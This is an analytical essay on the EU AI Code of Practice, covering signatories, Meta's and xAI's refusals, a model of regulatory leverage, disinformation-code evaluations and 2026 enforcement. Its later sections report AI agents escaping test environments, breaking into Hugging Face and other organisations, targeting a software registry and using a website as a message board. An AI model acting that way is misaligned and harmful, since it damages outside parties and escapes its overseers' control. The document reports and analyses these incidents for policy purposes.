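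Chinese developers also stayed out. Alibaba had discussed the copyright chapter with Alexander Peukert, one of its two authors, but did not sign. Chinese developers have not publicized their refusal as Meta has, so we can only guess at their motives. Many of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the AI Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties. That would make the transparency chapter less useful to them, but the exemption does not cover copyright, so it would not explain why they turned down the copyright chapter.

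A firm that hasn't signed hasn't necessarily refused. Hugging Face, for example, is best known for hosting other people's models and may see little need for the code. Of the eight providers in the meeting log of Peukert, one of the drafters, only Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, so meeting a drafter in private didn't always lead to signing.

### Meta's reasons

Meta first announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, according to Nemitz and Oueslati. The second draft was then the latest public version. Meta confirmed its decision on 18 July, eight days after the final text came out. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews reported. He also warned that it could "throttle" innovation in Europe. The City AM article *Meta* links this warning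 especially to smaller firms that lack Meta's resources for compliance.

The first reason, legal uncertainty, is partly right, since a firm can follow the code and still lose a case. But a firm outside the code has even less guidance. Legal uncertainty is therefore a rather weak reason to do without a code, though it is a reason to want a better one.

The complaint about scope was weaker in July than in February, because the chairs had since cut back some measures that went beyond the Act, such as the publication of risk reports. Kaplan did not name the measures he still objected to, which makes his claim hard to check. Aleph Alpha and Mistral, both far smaller than Meta, signed.

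Meta did not change its position on this code in 2026, although it announced on 28 July that it would sign the separate code on labelling AI-generated content (PPC Land, 2026).

### xAI and the three codes

xAI's choice was more unusual. It accepted the longest and most technical chapter and rejected the two short ones, saying at the time that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached.

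Peukert concludes that the Commission in effect turned one code into three by accepting this signature. This matters legally because a firm can sign one of three separate codes, but following a third of a single code might not be enough to demonstrate compliance with anything.

The AI Act provides for partial signature only by providers whose models pose no systemic risk, and they may leave out the safety chapter. xAI instead signed only the safety chapter. Peukert reasons that if this is allowed, a provider should also be able to sign just the copyright chapter or just the transparency chapter.

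The Commission's own documents are inconsistent about whether a provider can sign only part of the code. The form that providers sign commits them to "the Code of Practice" as a single text, but the Commission tells providers that if they opt out of a chapter, they lose the code's benefits "in that respect", which implies that they keep the rest. Peukert doubts that the question will ever reach the EU's highest court, because providers benefit from the flexibility and the Commission is unlikely to challenge its own practice. He seems right about how the code now works, but the practice depends more on the Commission's tolerance than on the text of the Act. A later Commission could revise the code and require providers to sign all of it.

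### A simple model of leverage

A firm will sign a code if following it costs no more than proving compliance another way. Suppose each unit of strictness costs a firm 2 and the alternative costs 12. The firm will then accept a strictness of up to 6. If enforcement is weak, the firm can submit less documentation and give the regulator fewer answers, so the alternative might cost only 8. The limit then falls to 4, although neither the law nor the firm's technology has changed. These numbers, and those below, are illustrative, not estimates of real costs.

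Firms differ in how easily they can do without a code. The next table shows three imaginary firms, each of which still pays 2 per unit of strictness.

| Firm | Cost of the alternative | Strictest code it would sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 |
| B | 12 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 4 |

If the drafters need only A and B to sign, they can write a code with a strictness of 6. If they decide they also need C, they have to lower it to 4, and A and B get the more lenient code even though they would have accepted the stricter one. C can have this effect without being the biggest firm or having the best arguments, as long as it has an easy alternative to signing and the drafters think they need its signature.

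The prospect of common rules, which the Commission could have written itself if the code had failed, can raise the strictness a firm will accept. If C believes that its refusal would make the code fail and that the Commission's rules would then cost it 14, it will accept a strictness of up to 7. If it thinks this outcome only half likely, the expected cost of refusing is 11, midway between 8 and 14, and its limit is 5.5. If C does not believe the threat, its limit stays at 4.

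The Commission could write common rules if the code was late or inadequate, but not because a particular firm had declined to sign an adequate one. This threat therefore gave providers as a group a reason to let the drafting succeed. However, a single provider that expected the others to sign could refuse without bringing common rules on itself.

Letting firms sign chapters separately probably gives the drafters less leverage on copyright, but it also keeps disputes about copyright from endangering signatures on the safety chapter. Suppose a firm rates the burden of the safety chapter at 4, against 9 for the alternative to signing, and the burden of the copyright chapter at 5, against 3. If it had to take both or neither, it would sign, because the total burden would be 9 rather than 12. If it can choose, it signs only the safety chapter, roughly as xAI did. But if the burden of the copyright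 chapter were 9, the firm would refuse the package, at 13 against 12, and letting it choose would secure its signature on safety.

The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal reasoned similarly in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which studies what happens when one body has the sole right to make a proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. For instance, a school board proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, the budget reverts to a fallback amount. Voters will accept a larger budget than they would like as long as they prefer it to the fallback, so the worse the fallback, the more the board can ask for.

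The chairs and the Commission were in the school board's position, and firms that didn't sign could fall back on proving compliance another way. However, a school board needs a majority, while the AI code needed no minimum number of signatures. The AI Office and the AI Board could have found the code adequate even if no firm had signed, so no firm had a legal veto. A firm could gain a veto in practice only if the Commission decided, for its own reasons, that the code would look like a failure without that firm.

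### Signatures as a measure of success

Nemitz and Oueslati claim that this happened. In June 2025 they wrote that some people in the EU had made Big Tech's signatures "the currency of the Code's success" because they wanted to look friendly to innovation and calm relations with Washington. Providers could then use the possibility of not signing to get a weaker text. Nemitz and Oueslati name no officials, but the Commission did behave as if signatures mattered. The code has no deadline for signing, yet the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before their duties began, and published the signatories' names.

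The drafting history only partly fits the argument. Meta made its February announcement between the second draft and the much softer third, as one would expect if the chairs were trying to win Meta back. If so, they failed, because Meta refused the final text as well, and they may have given up measures that other firms would have accepted, as in the example where A and B benefit from C's threat. But other providers had also objected to the second draft, and nobody outside the process can separate Meta's influence from theirs.

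After the third draft in March, the chairs tightened the rules on fundamental rights and infringing outputs, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic still signed. These firms were evidently willing to accept stricter rules on those two points than the third draft contained, which is harder to reconcile with the view that the chairs simply capitulated. But the chairs also dropped the measure on third-party training data, so they may have been trading one thing for another, and the overall burden on providers may hardly have risen.

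Explaining its decision to sign, Google said the final version was closer to Europe's "innovation and economic goals" than the code had been at the start, and it thanked the Commission for the chance to comment. It still complained of departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Such public complaints are poor evidence of what a firm would refuse, because they could come from a firm that was close to refusing or from one that would accept stricter terms but hoped for a softer text at the next revision.

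Nemitz and Oueslati argued, in effect, that the Commission did not need the model's firm C. They said it could adopt the code without the companies' signatures, "potentially in a more rigorous version", and so make it the official way to assess whether providers complied with the Act.

Nemitz and Oueslati's general point is sound, but they overstated the Commission's powers. The Commission could have asked the chairs for a stricter text and then declared it adequate. It could not easily have forced that text on firms that had not signed, because the Act lets them comply by other adequate means. Nemitz and Oueslati also wrote that the Commission would "have to" propose alternative rules if Big Tech stayed out, but the Act only permitted such rules, and only if the code was late or inadequate. Their answer became weaker in July 2026, when the legislature removed the procedure for giving a code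 general validity.

A strict code with few signatories would still have been a useful standard for judging firms that did not sign. The main loss would have been political, and the Commission was under considerable political pressure in the summer of 2025.

### Pressure from Washington

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code as then drafted. The third draft was public, and the chairs were working on the final one. Bloomberg reported that the Mission had also approached several European governments.

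Pressure of this kind can affect a firm's decision in two ways. If a company expects Washington to retaliate against any European fine, it may conclude that the Commission will be slow to impose one, which makes refusing to sign less risky. Refusing may also win the company some goodwill at home. Nemitz and Oueslati asserted that US companies had used non-signing to signal support for their government.

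That describes Meta at most. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI are also American, and all signed within weeks of the final text, about three months after the letter. If Washington wanted American firms to boycott the code, it did not succeed. The letter may have affected the Commission more than the companies, for example by making it keener for American firms to sign, but there is no direct evidence of that either.

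The pressure has continued into the enforcement period. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned Bertuzzi in August 2026 that the US administration could treat enforcement of the AI Act as "an attack on US commercial interests", as it had done with the EU's rules on digital markets. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Companies will presumably judge that commitment by how the Commission treats an American firm that resists.

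### What refusal has cost Meta

Up to December 2026, refusal seems to have given very little leverage. The Commission could not fine any provider during the first year. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The 2027 deadline covers the Llama models Meta had released in Europe before 2 August 2025.

Newer models do not get the extra time. On 12 October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude in coding and professional work. If Meta offers the model in the EU, publishing the weights would probably not spare it much paperwork, because the Act withholds the open-source exemption from models with systemic risk, and a model as capable as Meta claims would very likely be one. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, argues that Meta's duties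 in Europe depend on whether it publishes the weights, which it had not decided, but this is true only of models without systemic risk.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Virkkunen would not name the recipients and that Meta did not immediately say whether it was among them. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them in recent months. That sounds like the lighter treatment the Commission had promised signatories, but she did not say that these providers were left out because they had signed. The copyright questions went to developers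 that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests, and signatories could be among them.

A firm that refuses to sign the code may still be judged against it. Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". He represents providers before the Office, so he has seen its approach directly, although his firm also sells help with such requests. If he is right, Meta has to do most of what a signatory does and also explain where it departs from the code. The Act itself requires less, because a provider must meet its legal duties but need not follow the chapters.

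By refusing to sign, Meta has also given up some influence. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the code consistently. Its discussions could shape what the Office regards as normal practice, and Meta does not take part as a signatory. Losing this influence may matter more than the extra paperwork, though a company of Meta's size can get a meeting with the Commission in other ways.

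Nemitz and Oueslati also predicted that American judges might treat a failure to follow the code as negligence and award punitive damages, but they cited no case. An injured person could use the code as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but an American court would not have to accept a voluntary European text as the standard.

The most visible scrutiny has fallen on two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission is investigating them over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more details in November. The incidents would have attracted investigations whether or not the companies had signed. But a company deciding whether to sign can see that signing does not protect it from investigation,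 and that the best-known refusal has so far led to no public case.

The Commission's limited capacity partly explains this. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that small has to choose its cases, and recent accidents are more urgent than a company's absence from the list of signatories.

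Meta's largest potential cost is a fine for breaking the Act, not for refusing the code. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly turnover. PPC Land puts Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at $56.31 billion, and at that rate the maximum would be about $6.8 billion. A signatory of the same size would face the same maximum but could cite its commitments under the code in its favour.

The Commission has good reason to test Meta's own measures before it revises the code. The next review is due by the summer of 2027, and signatories will be free to reject any new version. If by then Meta has gone two years without having to justify its measures, OpenAI or Google could reasonably decide that relying on their own measures would be easier than they thought in 2025. If either threatened to leave, it would do more damage than Meta's continued absence, because the Commission has already counted their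 signatures as a success.

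## Do signatories keep their commitments, and can anyone make them?

As far as outsiders can tell from the platforms' own reports, large platforms have only partly kept many of their commitments under the disinformation code. Less is public about the AI code, because signatories send their most detailed reports to the AI Office. With both codes, it is often hard to tell whether a firm has broken a commitment or just published too little to check.

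### How researchers scored seven services

*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer 2025), from the European Digital Media Observatory, is the most detailed evaluation of the disinformation code. It assesses Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, Bing, LinkedIn and TikTok against eight of the code's 44 commitments. The study covers January to June 2024, before the platforms reduced the number of commitments they were signed up to.

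Two reviewers checked each service's report against a list of mostly yes-or-no questions. For Commitment 31, on using fact-checks, they asked whether the platform had explained how it labels false content and whether it notifies the people who posted it. They then looked for figures, such as the number of labelled posts and the effect on sharing, and tried to confirm them from other sources. After comparing notes, the team gave each firm one rating per commitment.

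| Commitment | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17. Media literacy | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| 21. Tools to identify disinformation | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| 26. Data for researchers | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| 27. Governance of access to sensitive data | Low | Low | Low | Partial |
| 28. Cooperation with researchers | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
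| 30. Cooperation with fact-checkers | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| 31. Use of fact-checks in services | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| 32. Information for fact-checkers | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

Only four of the 32 ratings are high, and at least three of those are doubtful. Botan and Meyer give one to TikTok's media literacy work, but rate the same work as partial in their detailed results. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), a peer-reviewed article that draws on the same assessment, lowers both of Google's high ratings to partial, with nearly the same notes. The fourth is TikTok's rating for researchers' data. Botan and Meyer justify it partly by TikTok's figures on uptake in each member state, but under Commitment 28 they write that TikTok published no data on uptake by researchers.

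The study's annex lists the questions but gives no rule for turning the answers into a rating, so a borderline case could easily receive either of two ratings. Microsoft's eight low ratings are probably more reliable because they are so consistent, though Botan and Meyer add that readers should consider them alongside the particular risks of Microsoft's services.

### Good reports and good conduct

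These ratings measure how complete and verifiable the reports were, although Botan and Meyer call them "compliance". A platform could score well by carefully documenting a modest programme, or badly by doing a lot and publishing only worldwide totals.

A low rating is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. Under Commitment 32, platforms promise to give fact-checkers information about the effect of their work, so a platform that can't point to any has probably broken the promise. Under Commitment 31, they promise to use fact-checks, which a platform might do without publishing any figures. The low ratings on Commitment 27 are weak evidence against any one firm, since the platforms were meant to create an independent body together.

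The team also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries between December 2024 and February 2025 to find out how well the measures worked. Their opinions sometimes contradict the ratings. TikTok scored high on data for researchers, but the experts rated its support for research as poor. One expert had found that the data TikTok supplied did not match what researchers could collect from the site themselves. Meta scored only partial on the same commitment, but the experts rated its support as excellent.

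However, these opinions are based on small numbers. The experts reported 17 research collaborations with Meta, two with TikTok and none with Microsoft. Microsoft's rating of "very poor" therefore reflects a lack of collaboration rather than bad experiences of it. All the experts belonged to the observatory's network or worked with it, so they were not a random sample of European researchers.

Botan concludes from the same survey that the platforms' cooperation with fact-checkers is "more performative than substantive". Fact-checkers told her that they rarely learn whether their work led to a label or reduced the reach of a post. This is a serious complaint, but the secrecy doesn't show that the partnerships are "not operational", as Botan infers, because a platform could act on every fact-check and tell nobody. She sensibly wants platforms to publish a minimum set of figures, such as how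 much a fact-check reduced the reach of a false post, which would show whether she is right.

Earlier academic work had the same limitation. *But did they really?*, which describes itself as the first comprehensive monitoring of the code's platform signatories, also started with the platforms' own reports, those of early 2023.

### What fact-checkers found

Fact-checkers can compare a platform's report with their own dealings with it. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) did this for the reports on the second half of 2024 in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025). The network is not neutral, because its members have a financial interest and it chairs the task force's group on fact-checking. But many of its findings are easy to check against the reports.

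Google, for example, wrote "not subscribed" for Search and YouTube in the fact-checking chapter, although both were still subscribed to most of its measures during the six months covered. This was a clear failure to report, but Google was at least partly keeping the commitment on Search, which was still showing fact-checks to users at the time.

The network is much harsher about YouTube, which it says has made "no effort whatsoever" to integrate fact-checks. In an earlier report, YouTube had listed agreements with "EU-based" fact-checkers that worked in countries such as Myanmar and Brazil. Botan and Meyer credit YouTube with showing fact-check panels alongside videos. The two accounts cover different halves of 2024, but that hardly explains the difference. Botan and Meyer give Search and YouTube a single rating, which could mostly reflect Search, so it doesn't show how far they disagree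 with the network about YouTube.

Microsoft once cited an agreement with the news agency AFP 41 times in a single report, mostly to show that it had a fact-checking programme in countries across Europe. The agreement was a subscription to AFP's fact-checking service, and the network objected to Microsoft presenting it as active cooperation. In its next report, Microsoft mentioned only "independent organizations" for Bing, without names or numbers. The criticism may have stopped a misleading claim, but it left outsiders with less to check.

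LinkedIn reports that its fact-checking partner reviewed 252 pieces of content in the first reporting period, 146 in a later one and 106 in the second half of 2024. These are tiny numbers for a service with about 52 million logged-in users a month in the EU. The figures alone don't show why the number fell. LinkedIn may have sent fewer posts for checking or removed more of them without help, or there may have been less disinformation to find.

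TikTok warns users who are about to share a video with unverified claims, and its most useful figure is the percentage who then don't share it. In the second half of 2024, this was 32.24% of EU users who saw the warning, up from 29.7% in the previous period. Some of them would have changed their minds without a warning, and TikTok would need a comparison group to find out how many. The figure also leaves out false videos that never got a warning.

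Meta does best. The network calls Meta's fact-checking programme "best-in-class in many respects", with 29 partners covering every member state except Malta. Most fact-checkers in the observatory's survey also rated their work with Meta as good or fair. This agreement is reassuring, but both sources depend heavily on organisations that have contracts with Meta.

### Google removes its fact-check snippets

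When someone searched for a claim that fact-checkers had examined, Google Search could show a short summary of their verdict with the result. These summaries relied on ClaimReview, a standard for tagging fact-checks so that software can read them. Fact-checkers did the tagging for free. In June 2025 Google announced on a developer blog that it would retire the feature.

Google reported that fact-checks had appeared in EU search results more than 120 million times every six months. EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025) calls the feature one of the most successful measures against disinformation on any very large service. As far as EFCSN knows, Google did not tell the code's task force about the change. EFCSN informed the Commission.

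Google probably did not break a commitment by removing the snippets, because it had left the fact-checking chapter in January. When it left, it said its services gave users other ways to judge information. The snippets, which it removed five months later, were among the most visible of these. Google might have removed them even if it had stayed in the chapter, but it would have had to explain the decision in its next report, and an auditor could have asked about it.

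The figure of 120 million counts how often a fact-check appeared on a screen, so it doesn't measure how many people read one or stopped believing a false claim. The network therefore relies on reach to argue that the feature worked, and evaluators criticise platforms for offering the same kind of evidence.

### The 2026 reports and the audits

The platforms' reports on the second half of 2025 appeared in the code's Transparency Centre on 24 March 2026, with separate chapters on elections and on crises such as the war in Ukraine. The Commission announced the reports but, as Digital Watch points out, did not assess whether the signatories had done enough.

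Audits could fill part of this gap. The commitments became auditable in July 2025, after the periods covered by all the evaluations above. An auditor can ask LinkedIn for internal records and find out why its count fell, which neither Botan and Meyer nor the fact-checkers could do. But an auditor can test only the commitments a platform still accepts, so no audit under the code will cover Google Search's use of fact-checks. The platform also chooses most of the benchmarks for the commitments that are audited.

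The Commission can enforce the Digital Services Act but not the code's commitments, and its fine against X did not rely on the code. The fact-checkers' network argues that in many cases platforms' "disconnect from the Code is actual evidence of their noncompliance" with the Act. This is too strong, since a platform may reduce risks in other ways. But the Commission could reasonably ask Google how it now reduces the risks that the snippets addressed, and treat a poor answer as evidence of noncompliance.

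### What AI companies must hand over

Unlike the disinformation code, the AI code has no public archive of reports. Signatories send their safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most, so researchers cannot compare signatories as Botan and Meyer compared platforms.

Some of what a signatory must produce is easy to check. Under Commitment 8, its framework must show, roughly, who oversees the management of systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The AI Office can compare this with the company's organisation chart. The same commitment requires a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder to verify from documents.

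In October 2026, more than 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave providers a legal analysis of this commitment and a checklist. It focused on the four responsibilities, on the view that they most needed clarification. A company that divided them differently in 2025 may have misread the commitment without trying to avoid it.

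Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the code. The week before, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as Stan reported.

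A company can manage its risks as the code requires and still have an accident, so the break-in does not prove that OpenAI had broken a commitment. OpenAI's description of its practices is not enough to establish whether it had. The AI Office would need to know whether OpenAI had considered this kind of escape in its risk assessment, and whether the safeguards in its framework were working when it happened.

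### Which incidents must a company report?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but it filed no formal report on a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software registry, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent security researchers revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious claim.

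In a third case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a message board. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported this. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that it had received a report, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. The Commission may have been referring to a different incident, or one of the articles may be wrong.

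The AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, which it defines by the harm they cause, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. It infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the one incident OpenAI definitely reported seems to be the worst. On a narrow reading, OpenAI could have kept its commitment in the RubyGems case and still left the AI Office to learn of the incident from outsiders four months later.

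That would be a flaw in the reporting rule more than a breach by the company. A failed attempt, or an escape that does no lasting damage, can reveal a weakness in a model's safeguards just as well as a successful attack. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster, and disclosed further cases. The framework is welcome, but the company can change it at any time.

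Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act applies to these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The main doubt, which Euronews raised in October, is whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Its duties fall on companies that place models on the market, and a company may be testing a model it has not released. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use, which would make little sense if the law excluded everything that happened before release.

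### What the AI Office can do, and has done

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from providers, evaluate their models and require access to them. The Commission can order a provider to comply with the Act or to reduce a risk, and as a last resort it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen points out two less obvious powers. The Commission can fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. Before it orders any measures, it will also normally hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

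The second power lets the Commission enforce the code indirectly. A signatory can leave the code at any time, but once the Commission has accepted the same commitments in a structured dialogue, the signatory cannot drop them as freely.

The AI Office titled its formal requests of 24 August "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for reports from firms that build on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The channels give a unit with only 36 staff some information that does not come from the providers.

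On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents at OpenAI. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He mentioned a possible recall, but also said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. He would not say when OpenAI had submitted its incident report, so outsiders could not judge whether the company had met the deadline.

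After this contact, the Commission formally demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the demand followed several cyberattacks by AI systems that were out of control. The AI Office had first looked at documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

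In November the Commission asked more questions. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission still had to ask for the number four months after the first incident became public, so the incident reports it had received evidently did not give it a full count.

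### Have signatories had an easier time?

So far, already being in contact with the AI Office seems to have mattered more than signing the code. The August requests went mostly to providers that were not already in contact with the office, and OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, were in contact.

Signing may still have helped them indirectly. A signatory deals regularly with the AI Office, for example through the taskforce, which makes it more likely to count as a provider in contact. But without the names of the companies that got the August requests, outsiders can't count how many had signed. A fair comparison would also need a signatory and a non-signatory with similar incidents, but both companies in the best-known cases have signed.

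The promised lighter treatment, if it exists, seems to end when something goes badly wrong. It should end then, because the Commission could hardly keep asking fewer questions after judging the two companies' documents insufficient.

### Verification or cooperation first?

Critics think the AI Office still relies too much on what companies tell it. In an open letter in November 2026, three research and campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests by using its other powers, including evaluating models,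 fining providers and removing models from the market.

Under the Act, for example, a model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train counts as having high-impact capabilities, and so faces stricter duties, unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider works out this figure itself. A company near the threshold could escape those duties through an honest mistake or a conveniently low estimate, and the AI Office would have trouble noticing without access to the records of the company or its cloud supplier.

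Test results raise a similar problem, because a company can run a dangerous-capability test carelessly, or choose one its model is likely to pass, and still report the result truthfully. To detect this, the AI Office would have to repeat the test or have someone else do it, and it has the power to do so. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

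There is also a reasonable case for starting with cooperation. Companies know far more about their models than the AI Office does, and they may disclose problems earlier if doing so does not lead straight to a penalty. Formal cases take staff away from other work. And since lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing, a court could overturn a hasty fine. The Commission has also used informal contacts to discuss planned changes to how OpenAI and other leading developers align and control their models.

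The events of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI reported its most serious incident, and both companies handed over documents before anyone compelled them to. But those documents were inadequate, and it was outside researchers who revealed the RubyGems incident. Cooperation therefore seems a sensible first step as long as companies expect formal measures to follow when it fails. The requests of October and November gave them some reason to expect that.

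The letter's case for verification is stronger than its case for the full range of sanctions. Fining a company or removing its model would be premature while the Commission is still trying to establish what happened. Evaluating the models involved would be the natural next step, because it would not depend on the companies' own descriptions.

Even good verification has a limit, because a company that cannot reliably tell what its own model is doing can report honestly to the AI Office and still be wrong. The Commission touched on this in November, when it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.
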